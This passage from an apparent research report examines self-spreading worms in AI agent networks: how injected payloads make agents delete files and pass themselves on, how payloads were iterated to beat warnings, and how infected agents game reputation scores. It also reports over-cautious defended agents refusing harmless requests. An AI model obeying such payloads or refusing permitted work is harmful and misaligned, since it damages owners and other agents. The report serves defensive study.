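Either worm could have done far more damage. WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours when its kill switch took effect, roughly seven hours into the attack. At that rate, the damage would have passed $200 billion after another eight hours and reached $3.9 trillion after 13. Halstead and Righetti think these totals are too high, because growth would have slowed as vulnerable machines ran out and defenders responded. They estimate that a worst-case version of either worm could have caused about $100 billion of damage in 2017, and use $150 billion as a rough upper limit on the damage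 from a worm today.

These figures don't carry over directly to agent networks. Halstead and Righetti estimate that each NotPetya infection cost about $17,000. If a worm infected all 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw at the same cost, the damage would be $680 million, which is less than WannaCry's. But the cost per agent could range from almost nothing for a hobbyist's agent to far more than $17,000 for one that controls a company's payments.

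### Do damaging worms need powerful exploits?

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to a highly damaging worm is obtaining an "elite exploit". This is their term for code that takes advantage of a flaw in widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action by the victim.

Halstead and Righetti's best evidence comes from 2017. The US National Security Agency had developed an elite exploit called EternalBlue by 2012, and a group known as the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. WannaCry used it four weeks later, and NotPetya used it in June. These are the only two significant worm attacks that Halstead and Righetti count between 2009 and 2025, which suggests that the lack of such an exploit had held earlier attackers back.

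They also estimated the chance that different attackers could complete each part of the work within a year:

| Attacker | Develop an elite exploit | Do everything else, given the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 0% | 1% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 33% | 100% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 95% | 100% |

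Developing the exploit is the harder part for every kind of attacker, but individuals face other obstacles too. A professional who already had the exploit would still have only an 8% chance of producing a working worm. The estimates in the middle rows are especially uncertain. For the team of ten, the median expert in the survey gave a 1% chance of developing an elite exploit, while the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting events, gave 25%.

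Shai-Hulud is a problem for the argument because it compromised hundreds of packages using stolen credentials and ordinary installation. Worms can also spread through common misconfigurations. In the laboratory, Guan and colleagues' adaptive worm succeeded about as often against bad settings and weak passwords as against documented software flaws. NotPetya used exploits, but it also spread by gaining administrator rights on local networks, and it entered the shipping company Maersk through a Ukrainian program installed on a single computer.

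Halstead and Righetti accept that elite exploits may not be necessary. Their expert reviewers suggested three alternatives: a worm that combines many weaker exploits, one that relies on users to do something, and an agent-driven polymorphic worm that changes its code to get around defences. Halstead and Righetti leave all three for later research.

An attacker probably needs an elite exploit to infect hundreds of thousands of machines in a few hours. An attacker who relies on misconfigurations has to find a different one on each machine, and a package worm spreads only when people install it. The slower spread gives defenders more time, but it doesn't limit the harm to each machine. Shai-Hulud has mainly stolen credentials, but the Tensorlake version could already delete files. An attacker could make deletion the main purpose without changing how the worm spreads. A careful estimate of what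 the npm worms have cost would test the bottleneck claim better than the two attacks of 2017 do.

### How much could AI add?

Two worms caused at least $1 billion of damage each in about 16 years, which implies a 13% chance of such a worm per year and average damage of roughly $1 billion a year. To estimate how AI might change these figures, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked respondents to suppose that an AI model enabled a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits within three months, and that anyone could download it without safeguards.

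Under that assumption, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. This is an average over widely differing outcomes. For example, a 5% chance of a $100 billion worm has an expected cost of $5 billion, although most years would pass without one. When survey respondents were asked directly about the overall risk, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

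Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, and four of the 17 in the second wave were cybersecurity experts. Halstead and Righetti say their numbers are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The direction of the change is easier to defend, because they think at least one individual hacker would release a destructive worm almost every year if able to. Making such attacks easier should therefore lead to more of them.

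The $1–10 billion increase also applies only if AI reaches that level of skill. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti consider both dates conservative, because exploit development improved dramatically with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in 2026. When they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version without strong safeguards, so they judged that AI had not yet met the condition.

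The danger may be greatest soon after a capable model becomes available. AI can help attackers find flaws and write exploits, and it can help defenders write patches, but it does less to get people to install those patches. Halstead and Righetti think the risk would rise for between two weeks and three months. After that, developers could increasingly use the same models to fix flaws before releasing their software, though the long-term effect is unclear.

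Patching would do little against a worm like Shai-Hulud, because a stolen publishing token works even when the software is up to date. The $1–10 billion estimate covers only the effect of making elite exploits easier to develop, so it excludes any damage AI adds by helping worms steal and use credentials.

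## Can agents be told or trained to refuse?

Instructions and training both help, but neither makes refusal certain. In one study, a one-paragraph warning stopped nearly every self-spreading payload. In another, a worm succeeded in 65% of trials without written rules, and in 55%, 53% and 37% under three increasingly strict sets of rules. Training can make a model resistant even when it is given no warning, and some models now refuse to help any text copy itself. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and some forms of caution make agents much less useful to each other.

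### A warning that worked

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the end of agents' default standing instructions, explaining that some agents carry self-spreading ideas or goals and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of such an idea or goal. The researchers asked agents to refuse these requests and help stop the spread. A language model wrote the paragraph in one attempt, and the researchers did not refine it.

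Their four action payloads, such as the one for deleting a user's files, then stopped spreading. The researchers next searched for payloads that could get past the warning, testing more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5 over 15 generations. The model that wrote the new versions had access to the failed conversations and information about the warning. No payload got further than one hop, and the most successful version of the advertisement payload infected a new agent only about 5% of the time. In a few cases, a warned agent carried out the action but refused to pass the payload on, which ends the outbreak but still causes harm if the action is deleting files.

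Warned agents also often persuaded infected ones to remove the payload from their standing instructions, partly because the warning had asked them to help. The warning can therefore protect agents whose owners never added it. One cured agent left itself a note to distrust its own files and to consult other agents when unsure, though consulting other agents could help a worm as easily as a defender.

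### Written rules that mostly failed

Zhang and colleagues tested rules that OpenClaw users had already published. Each set in this table includes the ones above it:

| Rules in the agent's files | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution, such as asking before acting externally | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Treat outside content as data, not instructions | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
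| Never change your own files because outside content asks | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Under the written rules, the rate for each route is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 trials per route, or 60 per row. With 60 trials, 55% is consistent with a true rate of about 42% to 67%, so general caution may have had no effect. The strictest rules almost certainly helped, since 37% is consistent with a true rate of about 26% to 49%. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for the rise from 65% to 75% on the skill route, but with 20 trials that is two extra infections.

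Few owners have even this much protection. Of 393 community templates for standing instructions, 55% contained no security rules. The paper reports both that fewer than five templates had rules protecting the agent's own files and that none did.

### Explaining the gap

Without a warning, the first infected agent in the *Mind Viruses* chains infected 61% of the agents it met, close to AgentWorm's 65%. *Mind Viruses* also tested its warning against payloads developed to defeat it, whereas AgentWorm's prompts followed fixed templates.

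The most obvious difference is that the successful warning named self-copying, while none of AgentWorm's rules did. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that all their successful payloads had to contain an explicit request for copies, so a warning about such requests covered them all. AgentWorm's rules also worked best once they named a step the worm has to take, changing the agent's files. But the strictest set of rules was also the longest, and nobody tested a rule about self-copying against AgentWorm.

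Zhang and colleagues emphasise the payload's location. They found that infected agents read the rule and the payload in the same file, gave them equal authority, and followed the payload because its steps were more concrete. In *Mind Viruses*, by contrast, a warned agent read the payload in someone else's message, while its own instructions were still free of it.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because AgentWorm's targets also started with clean files. Under the strictest rules, every successful infection therefore began with an agent breaking the rule before the payload was in the file. The published results for the written rules don't separate persistence, execution and propagation, so they don't show how often the rules failed at each stage. The payload's location was not decisive in *Mind Viruses* either, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the cured agents all rejected payloads in their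 own standing instructions.

AgentWorm's rules protected agents running MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, while the search for payloads that could beat the warning used only Claude Haiku 4.5. The results for the rules are not broken down by model, and a breakdown would mean little with only about five trials per model on each route.

Extra attempts probably account for part of the gap. AgentWorm could try each target up to three times, while a mind virus got one meeting. If the attempts were independent, the 35% success rate for direct messages under the strictest rules would correspond to about 13% per attempt, which is much closer to the results with the warning, though still higher.

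The data therefore rule out location as a complete explanation but cannot separate the effects of wording, model and number of attempts. Researchers could separate them with a fairly simple experiment that gives AgentWorm's targets the *Mind Viruses* paragraph. Some agents would get the paragraph before the payload arrives and others after the payload is in the file, with both versions run on the same models and one attempt each.

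### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to give some kinds of text priority over others. The system prompt usually ranks highest, then the user's requests, then web pages and other tool results. The training examples contain conflicts between these ranks, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that ordinary training data reinforces this, because models in recorded conversations nearly always obey the system prompt.

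OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5-Mini on *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for teaching models to handle conflicting instructions. The model's score on conflicts between the system prompt and the user rose from 84% to 95%, and on conflicts between the developer and the user from 83% to 95%. On conflicts between the system prompt and the developer, it stayed at 86%. Results on difficult science and mathematics questions barely changed, but the model's win rate in chat comparisons with the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

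*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways that ranking instructions can fail. A model may miss a relevant instruction, misjudge which instruction takes priority, or reason correctly but then give an answer that breaks the rule. In a long conversation, many turns may separate a rule from the request that conflicts with it. Attackers can also forge the labels that mark a text's rank, so that a web page appears to come from a more trusted source.

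Training a model to rank instructions makes a first infection less likely, but it could make an existing one more stable if the worm writes to the agent's standing instructions. OpenClaw puts the files that hold these instructions in the system prompt, so a model that ranks instructions perfectly would give the payload top priority. Messages between agents can also be ranked too highly. In *Mind Viruses*, they arrived in the user prompt, where a model trained this way might give a stranger's message the same weight as its owner's.

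### Refusing to help anything spread

A model that objects to self-copying as such can refuse self-copying text wherever it appears. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the payload in its own standing instructions as a worm. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined on the grounds that a self-copying mechanism is unsafe even if it currently carries nothing harmful. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that Sonnet behaves as if it always had the warning.

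The researchers also acknowledge that their search rarely produced subtle payloads, so a worm whose copying looks like ordinary work, such as recommending a skill to a colleague, might still get through. Agents could also refuse legitimate requests. For example, a planner may have good reason to ask each worker to adopt a new file-naming rule and tell its own assistants about it. The study did not measure how often Sonnet, or an agent with the warning, would refuse such a request.

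Greater capability does not by itself make agents refuse malicious instructions. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* tested two families of open models in chains of code-writing agents and found that larger models carried out such instructions more faithfully. Lee and Tiwari had earlier found much the same with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

### Injection results for recent models

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed the card, attacks on the related model Fable 5 succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tests, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

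OpenAI's August update for GPT-5.6 separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect ones hidden in material the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Most text worms rely on indirect attacks, so the indirect rates are the relevant ones here. The two companies used different attacks, so their results can't show whose models are safer.

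These averages can also make a model look safer against worms than it is, because a company averages over many attacks, most of which fail, while a worm's author can test thousands and release the best one. In the larger simulated networks in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, at least 69% of clean assistants that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal, including those running GPT-5.6 Luna.

### What caution costs

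An agent that refuses every request will never carry out a malicious one. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how far different defences pushed agents towards refusing everything. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction intended to make the team cause an explosion. They ran 36 simulations of each defence on each of five OpenAI models.

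Two of the four defences were instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to work against the spread of malicious instructions. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also alerted the other agents. The remembered requests were unrelated to explosions. One, for example, was to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

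To measure cooperation, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many they followed:

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 87% | 52% |
| Active instructions | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

The instructions raised safety by about ten points but lowered cooperation by 26 to 35 points. One version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion under either set of instructions, but it followed only 26% of harmless requests with the passive set and 17% with the active set, compared with 92% without instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo became less safe with instructions, avoiding an explosion in 67% to 72% of simulations, compared with 86% without them.

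The vaccines did not lower the agents' scores on this measure, so the "tax" in the title is avoidable. An example may teach a model which requests to refuse better than a general order to be suspicious does. The agents mostly reworded the malicious instruction when they passed it on, so the protection did not depend on recognising a fixed text. But all the models date from 2024 or earlier, the attacks were simple, and following odd requests is only a rough measure of how well a team works together. The test is worth repeating with current models and the *Mind Viruses* warning.

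*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* reports that defending a model against injection can make it mishandle ordinary text, a problem that a test of willingness to obey can miss. Its benchmark checks whether a model obeys an instruction in a document, ignores it, or handles it correctly as part of the text. If asked to translate a letter that ends with a request to return a form by Friday, a heavily defended model might leave that sentence out. It would resist the instruction but get the translation wrong. The paper finds this trade-off across a diverse set of models and argues that stronger defences against injection inevitably bring it.

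### Why repeated attempts matter

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program running it normally picks one partly at random. Training and warnings can make a harmful answer very unlikely, but they do not reliably make it impossible. Removing the randomness would not solve the problem, because an attacker can change the wording and try again.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

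| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Repeated attacks on a real model are not fully independent. VentureBeat reports a test from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeating the attack helped less.

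In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. An agent's environment can evidently matter as much as the model it runs.

An imperfect defence can still stop an outbreak. With five contacts per cycle, a worm that succeeds 65% of the time dies out only if owners clean more than about 76% of infected agents per cycle. AgentWorm's strictest written rules would lower that threshold to 65%. A warning that cut the worm's success rate to 5% would lower it to 20%, a much more realistic target. But a 5% success rate would still be too high for an agent that controls a company's payments, because one successful attempt could empty an account. Such an agent also needs limits that the model cannot override.

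## Can reputation systems keep infected agents out?

A reputation system scores participants by their past conduct to decide whom to trust. It can restrict newcomers, expose bad publishers and stop a worm whose attempts to spread seldom succeed. It reacts too late to a fast worm, because the worm takes over agents that already have good records. Under one common formula, an agent with 98 good acts scores 0.99, and five attempts to spread a worm would lower that only to 0.94.

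### Two ways to keep score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, took their formula from statistics:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The score estimates the chance that the participant's next act will be good. A participant with no record scores 0.5, and one with seven good acts and one bad act scores 0.8. The design also allows a report to count for more if the transaction was valuable or the reporter has a good reputation, and allows old reports to lose weight gradually.

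EigenTrust builds the reporter's reputation into every score. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it in 2003 for file-sharing networks, mainly to reduce downloads of fake files. Each peer subtracts its bad exchanges with another peer from its good ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides its results by their total, so that the shares of trust it gives out add up to 1. The system combines everyone's shares:

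tᵢ = (1 − a)(c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + apᵢ

Here tᵢ is the network's overall trust in peer i, and c₁ᵢ is the share of peer 1's trust that goes to peer i. pᵢ is a head start for a few peers that the designers trust from the outset, such as the network's founders, and the weight a sets how much it counts. The system repeats the calculation until the values settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

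Suppose a network has three agents: a planner, a coder and a tester. The planner has the whole head start. It has had eight more good exchanges than bad ones with the coder, and two more with the tester, so it gives the coder 0.8 of its trust and the tester 0.2. The coder and tester trust only the planner. If a is 0.2, the overall trust scores are 0.56 for the planner, 0.36 for the coder and 0.09 for the tester.

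Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks with 63 honest peers and varying numbers of malicious ones. When 40% of all peers were malicious and vouched for each other, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest peers' mistakes accounted for much of that 10%.

### When a trusted agent becomes infected

The malicious peers in that simulation had to earn trust from honest ones. A worm doesn't, because it takes over agents that have already earned it. Suppose it infects the coder and the tester, which then vouch only for each other:

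| Situation | Planner | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody infected | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Coder and tester infected | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Planner stops trusting them | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The infected pair now holds 80% of the network's trust, and the tester's score has quadrupled. The pair will lose all of that trust once the planner stops trusting both agents, but the planner's records of earlier good exchanges delay this. The planner would need eight bad exchanges with the coder and two with the tester to cancel those records.

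The beta score has the same problem. The agent with 98 good acts would need 99 bad ones to fall below 0.5. Gradually discounting old conduct shortens the delay. If each new act reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, a long-trusted agent's good acts add up to a weight of ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), however many there were:

| Bad acts in a row | Score without discounting | Score with 10% discounting |
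|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Seven bad acts now lower the agent's score below 0.5. That is still too slow to stop AgentWorm, which succeeded in 63% of its trials. Seven attempts would infect 4.4 other agents on average, so R would be about 4.4 even if the network excluded every infected agent after its seventh attempt. At five contacts per cycle, the seventh attempt comes during the second cycle. By the end of that cycle, one infection would have grown to about 17. Each newly infected agent also has its own good record, so the delay starts again at every hop.

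Faster discounting lowers a misbehaving agent's score sooner, but it also penalizes honest mistakes more heavily. If each act halves the weight of earlier ones, two bad acts take an agent's score below 0.5, but a single honest mistake takes it to exactly 0.5, and no agent can score above 0.75.

These figures also assume that somebody reports every attempt. An agent that has accepted the payload is unlikely to report it, so reports would come only from the 37% of attempts that fail. It would take about 19 attempts to produce seven reports, and by then the sender would have infected about 12 others. If the newly infected agents also submitted good reports about the sender, its score would settle at an average of about 0.61, and the network might never exclude it.

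A network could instead count one reported attempt to spread as 100 bad acts, which would lower even the score of the agent with 98 good acts to below 0.5. But an average of 1.7 attempts (0.63 ÷ 0.37) would succeed before one failed and was reported, so R would still be above 1. An infected agent could also get a healthy agent excluded with one false report.

Agents that keep no formal scores are slow to react for a similar reason. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how often agents spent part of a limited budget on checking teammates. The agents checked a teammate less once it seemed reliable, and more again after it failed. But the agent that never came to trust anyone lost every scenario in which something went wrong, almost always because of penalties for indecision.

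### Attacks that a worm gets for free

An ordinary attacker has to spend time or money on most of the standard attacks against reputation systems, but a worm gets much of the same benefit just by spreading.

One way to cheat a reputation system is to create many false identities that praise each other, which John Douceur named the Sybil attack in 2002. EigenTrust weakens such a group by giving the network's founders a head start in trust, but its simulations also sent 10% of downloads to peers with no trust so that newcomers could prove themselves. An attacker with thousands of new identities could receive most of that 10%. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each newcomer solve a puzzle that a computer could not, but this is a poor barrier when the legitimate newcomers are AI agents.

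Every agent a worm infects already has a real account and history, so the worm doesn't need false identities. Several peers calculate each EigenTrust score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a bloc of more than 40% of the network could influence the results. The designers thought a bloc that large was unlikely without false identities, but a worm could create one by infecting enough agents.

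An attacker with a bad reputation can also abandon it and return under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the problem of easily replaced names in 2001. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines it in markets where AI agents sell services. In the paper's model, an agent weighs the immediate gain from cheating against the future income it would lose and the cost of rebuilding a reputation. Requiring a deposit that agents forfeit if they cheat makes cheating less attractive but also makes honest work more expensive.

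The threat of losing reputation, future income or a deposit does little to deter a worm's author, because all three belong to the infected agent's owner. The author doesn't need to create a new identity either, because the worm can move to another agent with a good reputation. A deposit might still encourage owners to protect their agents and clean them quickly.

False accusation works best for attackers who already have good reputations, and infected agents often do. An infected agent could report any healthy agent that refuses the payload or warns others about it. EigenTrust limits the damage by treating negative trust scores as zero, so an accuser can withhold its own trust but can't cancel anyone else's. But this also means that EigenTrust can't distinguish a peer that has behaved badly from a stranger.

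Attackers can also mix good conduct with bad. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. In one EigenTrust simulation, malicious peers did the most harm when half their files were genuine, and 28% of all downloads were then fake. Attackers needed less effort when they divided the work, with some peers sharing only genuine files and passing the trust they earned to others that shared only fakes.

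A worm can keep its host's reputation up by letting the host do its normal work. If each rating counts 10% less than the one after it, an infected agent that does two jobs well for every attempt to spread would never score below about 0.6 out of 1. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that EigenTrust does not address the threat of a peer that sends a virus with every hundredth file and otherwise sends genuine ones.

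Infected agents could mislead people as well as scoring systems. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes two compromised agents that confirm each other's work, so users see it marked as independently verified. It also warns that a highly rated agent may repeat instructions planted in a low-rated agent's output.

### What a signature proves

Reputation scores are of little use if anyone can post under anyone else's name. Signed identities prevent this by giving each agent a secret key for signing its messages, and others can check the signature without having the key. But an infected agent still has its key, so any message the worm sends from that agent carries a valid signature.

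The largest experiment with public identities for agents is probably ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain. According to *AgentValve* (2026), the registries have been running since January 2026. One holds identities, another holds feedback, and the third is for independent checks of agents' work. In April, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) described the third as not yet meaningfully populated.

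The feedback is easy to fake. *AgentValve* reports that more than 98% of the records on three blockchains include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single record is enough to fabricate a reputation, which costs $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The registry uses a plain average, so one extreme rating can change an agent's standing. The only safeguard it enforces is that owners can't rate their own agents, which they can get around by opening another account. The paper recommends tying feedback to transactions that others can verify.

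*AgentValve* proposes limiting the total trust that honest agents extend to any group, so that false identities inside the group can't increase it by praising each other. This is a good defence against false identities, but it would do less against a worm, which takes over agents that honest ones already trust, as the planner trusted the coder.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests replacing a single reputation score with a collection of signed credentials, each covering one kind of work. This would make it harder for an agent to build a reputation on easy tasks and then use it to obtain risky ones. But an infected translation agent could send a payload with its translations, and its translation credential would still be accurate.

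Publishers could sign skills in the same way. Checking the signatures would help OpenClaw detect packages that had been altered or published under another name. There seem to be no published tests of how much this would reduce a worm's spread, and the Tensorlake worm had valid provenance certificates, which is a discouraging precedent. A signature is more useful if the key stays on a separate device and a person approves each release, because then a worm on the developer's computer can't sign anything by itself.

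### Trust scores for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to adapt reputation scores to teams of agents. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) scores each agent on its contribution to earlier answers and weights its later answers by that score. This could reduce the influence of an agent that gives bad answers, but an infected agent that shows no symptoms might still give good answers and keep a high score.

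Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, address agents that behave well until a trigger makes them malicious. Their system combines inspection of individual messages with a beta score:

1. A small model screens each message and lets through those that are clearly harmless.
2. A jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise votes on the rest. Each vote counts according to the juror's trust score and stated confidence.
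3. The result changes the sender's score, and a bad act counts for much more than a good one.
4. If the score falls below 0.3, the system disconnects the agent and starts a clean replacement.

The researchers tested DynaTrust on four agent frameworks and five models, with five ordinary programming tasks for every malicious one. It blocked 92.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. A stricter version, which disconnected agents after one failed check, blocked 94.8% but wrongly flagged 15.3%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 85% to 67%.

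Most of DynaTrust's protection came from inspecting messages. With the score history switched off, the rest of the system blocked about 80% of attacks, averaged over the frameworks and models. Adding the history raised that to 92% and cut false alarms by about two thirds. If a worm's messages were as easy to recognise as these attacks, blocking 80% of them would reduce R from 3.15 to 0.63 and end the outbreak without any reputation scores. But the attacks came from a standard collection of openly harmful requests, and a recommendation to install a skill would be harder to spot.

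The score itself can take many turns to exclude an attacker. In a longer test, an agent mixed 20 attacks with normal work over 100 turns. Its score dropped after an attack on turn 7, partly recovered, and dropped again on turn 34. The system disconnected it on turn 69, when the score reached 0.226.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the jury works only if most of its members are honest. Malicious agents that dominated one area of expertise could approve each other's messages. A worm might gain this dominance by infecting a company's coding agents, since those agents would probably also be the jurors for messages about code.

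### Finding infected agents by their connections

A score based on one agent's conduct doesn't account for which agents have exchanged messages. Graph-based detectors use this information, much as contact tracers do in an epidemic. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents agents as points and their messages as links between them. After each round of conversation, a neural network analyzes the messages and estimates the chance that each agent is compromised. The system then blocks outgoing messages from the suspected agents.

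The researchers trained G-Safeguard on teams of eight agents and then tested it on larger teams without retraining. After three rounds, about 51% of agents in a team of 65 were giving wrong or malicious answers without G-Safeguard, compared with 12% with it. In a team of 80, the figures were 23% and 2%. But when attackers used malicious tools against agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts.

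G-Safeguard looks for attackers, but agents infected by those attackers can keep spreading the attack after the attackers are gone. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *INFA-Guard* by defending a team against only the original attackers. After three rounds, the share of misbehaving agents was 11 percentage points higher in memory attacks and 30 points higher in tool attacks than when they also treated the infected agents.

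INFA-Guard identifies attackers and infected agents separately. It replaces attackers with copies of a healthy agent and removes malicious content from infected agents' replies. It also uses a rule from contact tracing that an infected agent must have at least one neighbour that is infected or an attacker. If an agent looks infected but all its neighbours look healthy, the system re-examines both the agent and its neighbours. The rule is sound when infection travels only by message, but it could mislead the system if an agent caught the infection from an old file in a shared store.

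Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, go further and try to reconstruct the path of an infection. Their system records each agent's messages, memory and tool results, starts from the most suspicious points, and works outward to find where the harmful content came from. It then corrects the source and has the affected agents redo their later work. The researchers compared it with INFA-Guard, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, a detector that also takes account of the order of messages. These were the attack success rates for agents arranged in a chain:

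| Defence | Misleading prompts | Malicious tools | False memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% | 29% |
| G-Safeguard | 27% | 27% | 11% |
| GUARDIAN | 31% | 24% | 13% |
| INFA-Guard | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| PropGuard | 16% | 6% | 7% |

The newest system did best, but its designers ran the comparison. INFA-Guard's designers had found in their own tests that it reduced the success rate of tool attacks to 2% with one model and 4% with another, far below the 20% shown here. The network layouts differed, so all of these figures may be correct, but the gap suggests that results depend heavily on the test.

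None of these experiments released a worm like AgentWorm. Many measured how a wrong answer to a quiz question spread through a team, and the detectors learned from labelled examples of similar attacks. An agent with a wrong answer reveals it in its next message, but an agent carrying a worm might do normal work for days before sending the payload. The detectors also need to see every agent's messages, which is feasible within one company but not among thousands of privately owned agents.

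Detectors such as G-Safeguard also need at least one round of conversation before they can act. Wang and colleagues accept that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. One round is still much faster than waiting for seven complaints about the same agent, and the detector can flag an agent with a perfect record.

### When a score can act in time

Whether a reputation system can stop an outbreak depends on how often the worm succeeds. If the network excludes an agent after seven failed attempts, and successful ones go unreported, R is below 1 only if fewer than one attempt in eight succeeds. AgentWorm's 63% success rate is far above that limit. But the warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested limited the best payload's success rate to about 5%. At that rate R would be about 0.37, so a modest scoring system could stop a worm that most agents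 already refuse. Without discounting, however, the agent with 98 good acts could continue until its ninety-ninth failure, and R would be about 5.

New agents have no good record for a worm to exploit. One bad act lowers a new agent's reputation score from 0.5 to 0.33, while it takes eight good acts to raise the score from 0.5 to 0.9. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes supervising agents with little reputation more closely and limiting the value of their transactions. This would restrict an attacker's new accounts, as long as the feedback used to score them came from real transactions.

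Reputation scores also work well for publishers, because many people can judge the same package. If 2,000 machines install an infected skill and 1% of their owners notice and report a problem, the marketplace receives 20 reports about one publisher. A private message usually has only one recipient, which may be infected before it can report anything. Publisher scores still fail at first when a worm steals a respected developer's account. A marketplace could reduce that risk by scoring each release separately, so that a new version would not inherit the full reputation of the old ones.

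Even excluding an agent after the first complaint about it would be too late to stop a fast worm that spreads by private message. The network would need limits that apply to every agent from the start, including those with perfect records.

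## What does isolation stop, and what does it cost?

Isolation limits what an agent can receive, change or send, regardless of its past behavior or its model's output. In AgentWorm's tests, a sandbox that discarded the agent's file changes stopped every infection. Blocking the agent's commands stopped the harmful action but hardly affected the spread. Isolation also prevents some useful work, because agents cooperate through the same messages and files that carry a worm. None of the public OpenClaw configurations that researchers examined had the sandbox switched on.

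A worm needs agents to read its payload, obey it, store it and send it on. Each kind of isolation mainly interferes with one of these steps.

### Limiting what agents can read

Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only the necessary connections between them. Guan and colleagues recommend it against their adaptive worm, along with zero-trust systems, which check identity and permission for every request, even one from inside the network. They tested neither defense, and ran their worm on a flat network where every machine could reach every other, which they call a worst case.

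In an agent network, segmentation has to cover message channels and shared stores as well as machines. Suppose a software company puts the agents that read customers' mail in one segment and the agents that write code in another. Bug reports pass between them on a form with fixed fields for the product, the version and the error number. This leaves no room for a payload, but it also means the coding agents don't get the customer's explanation of what went wrong.

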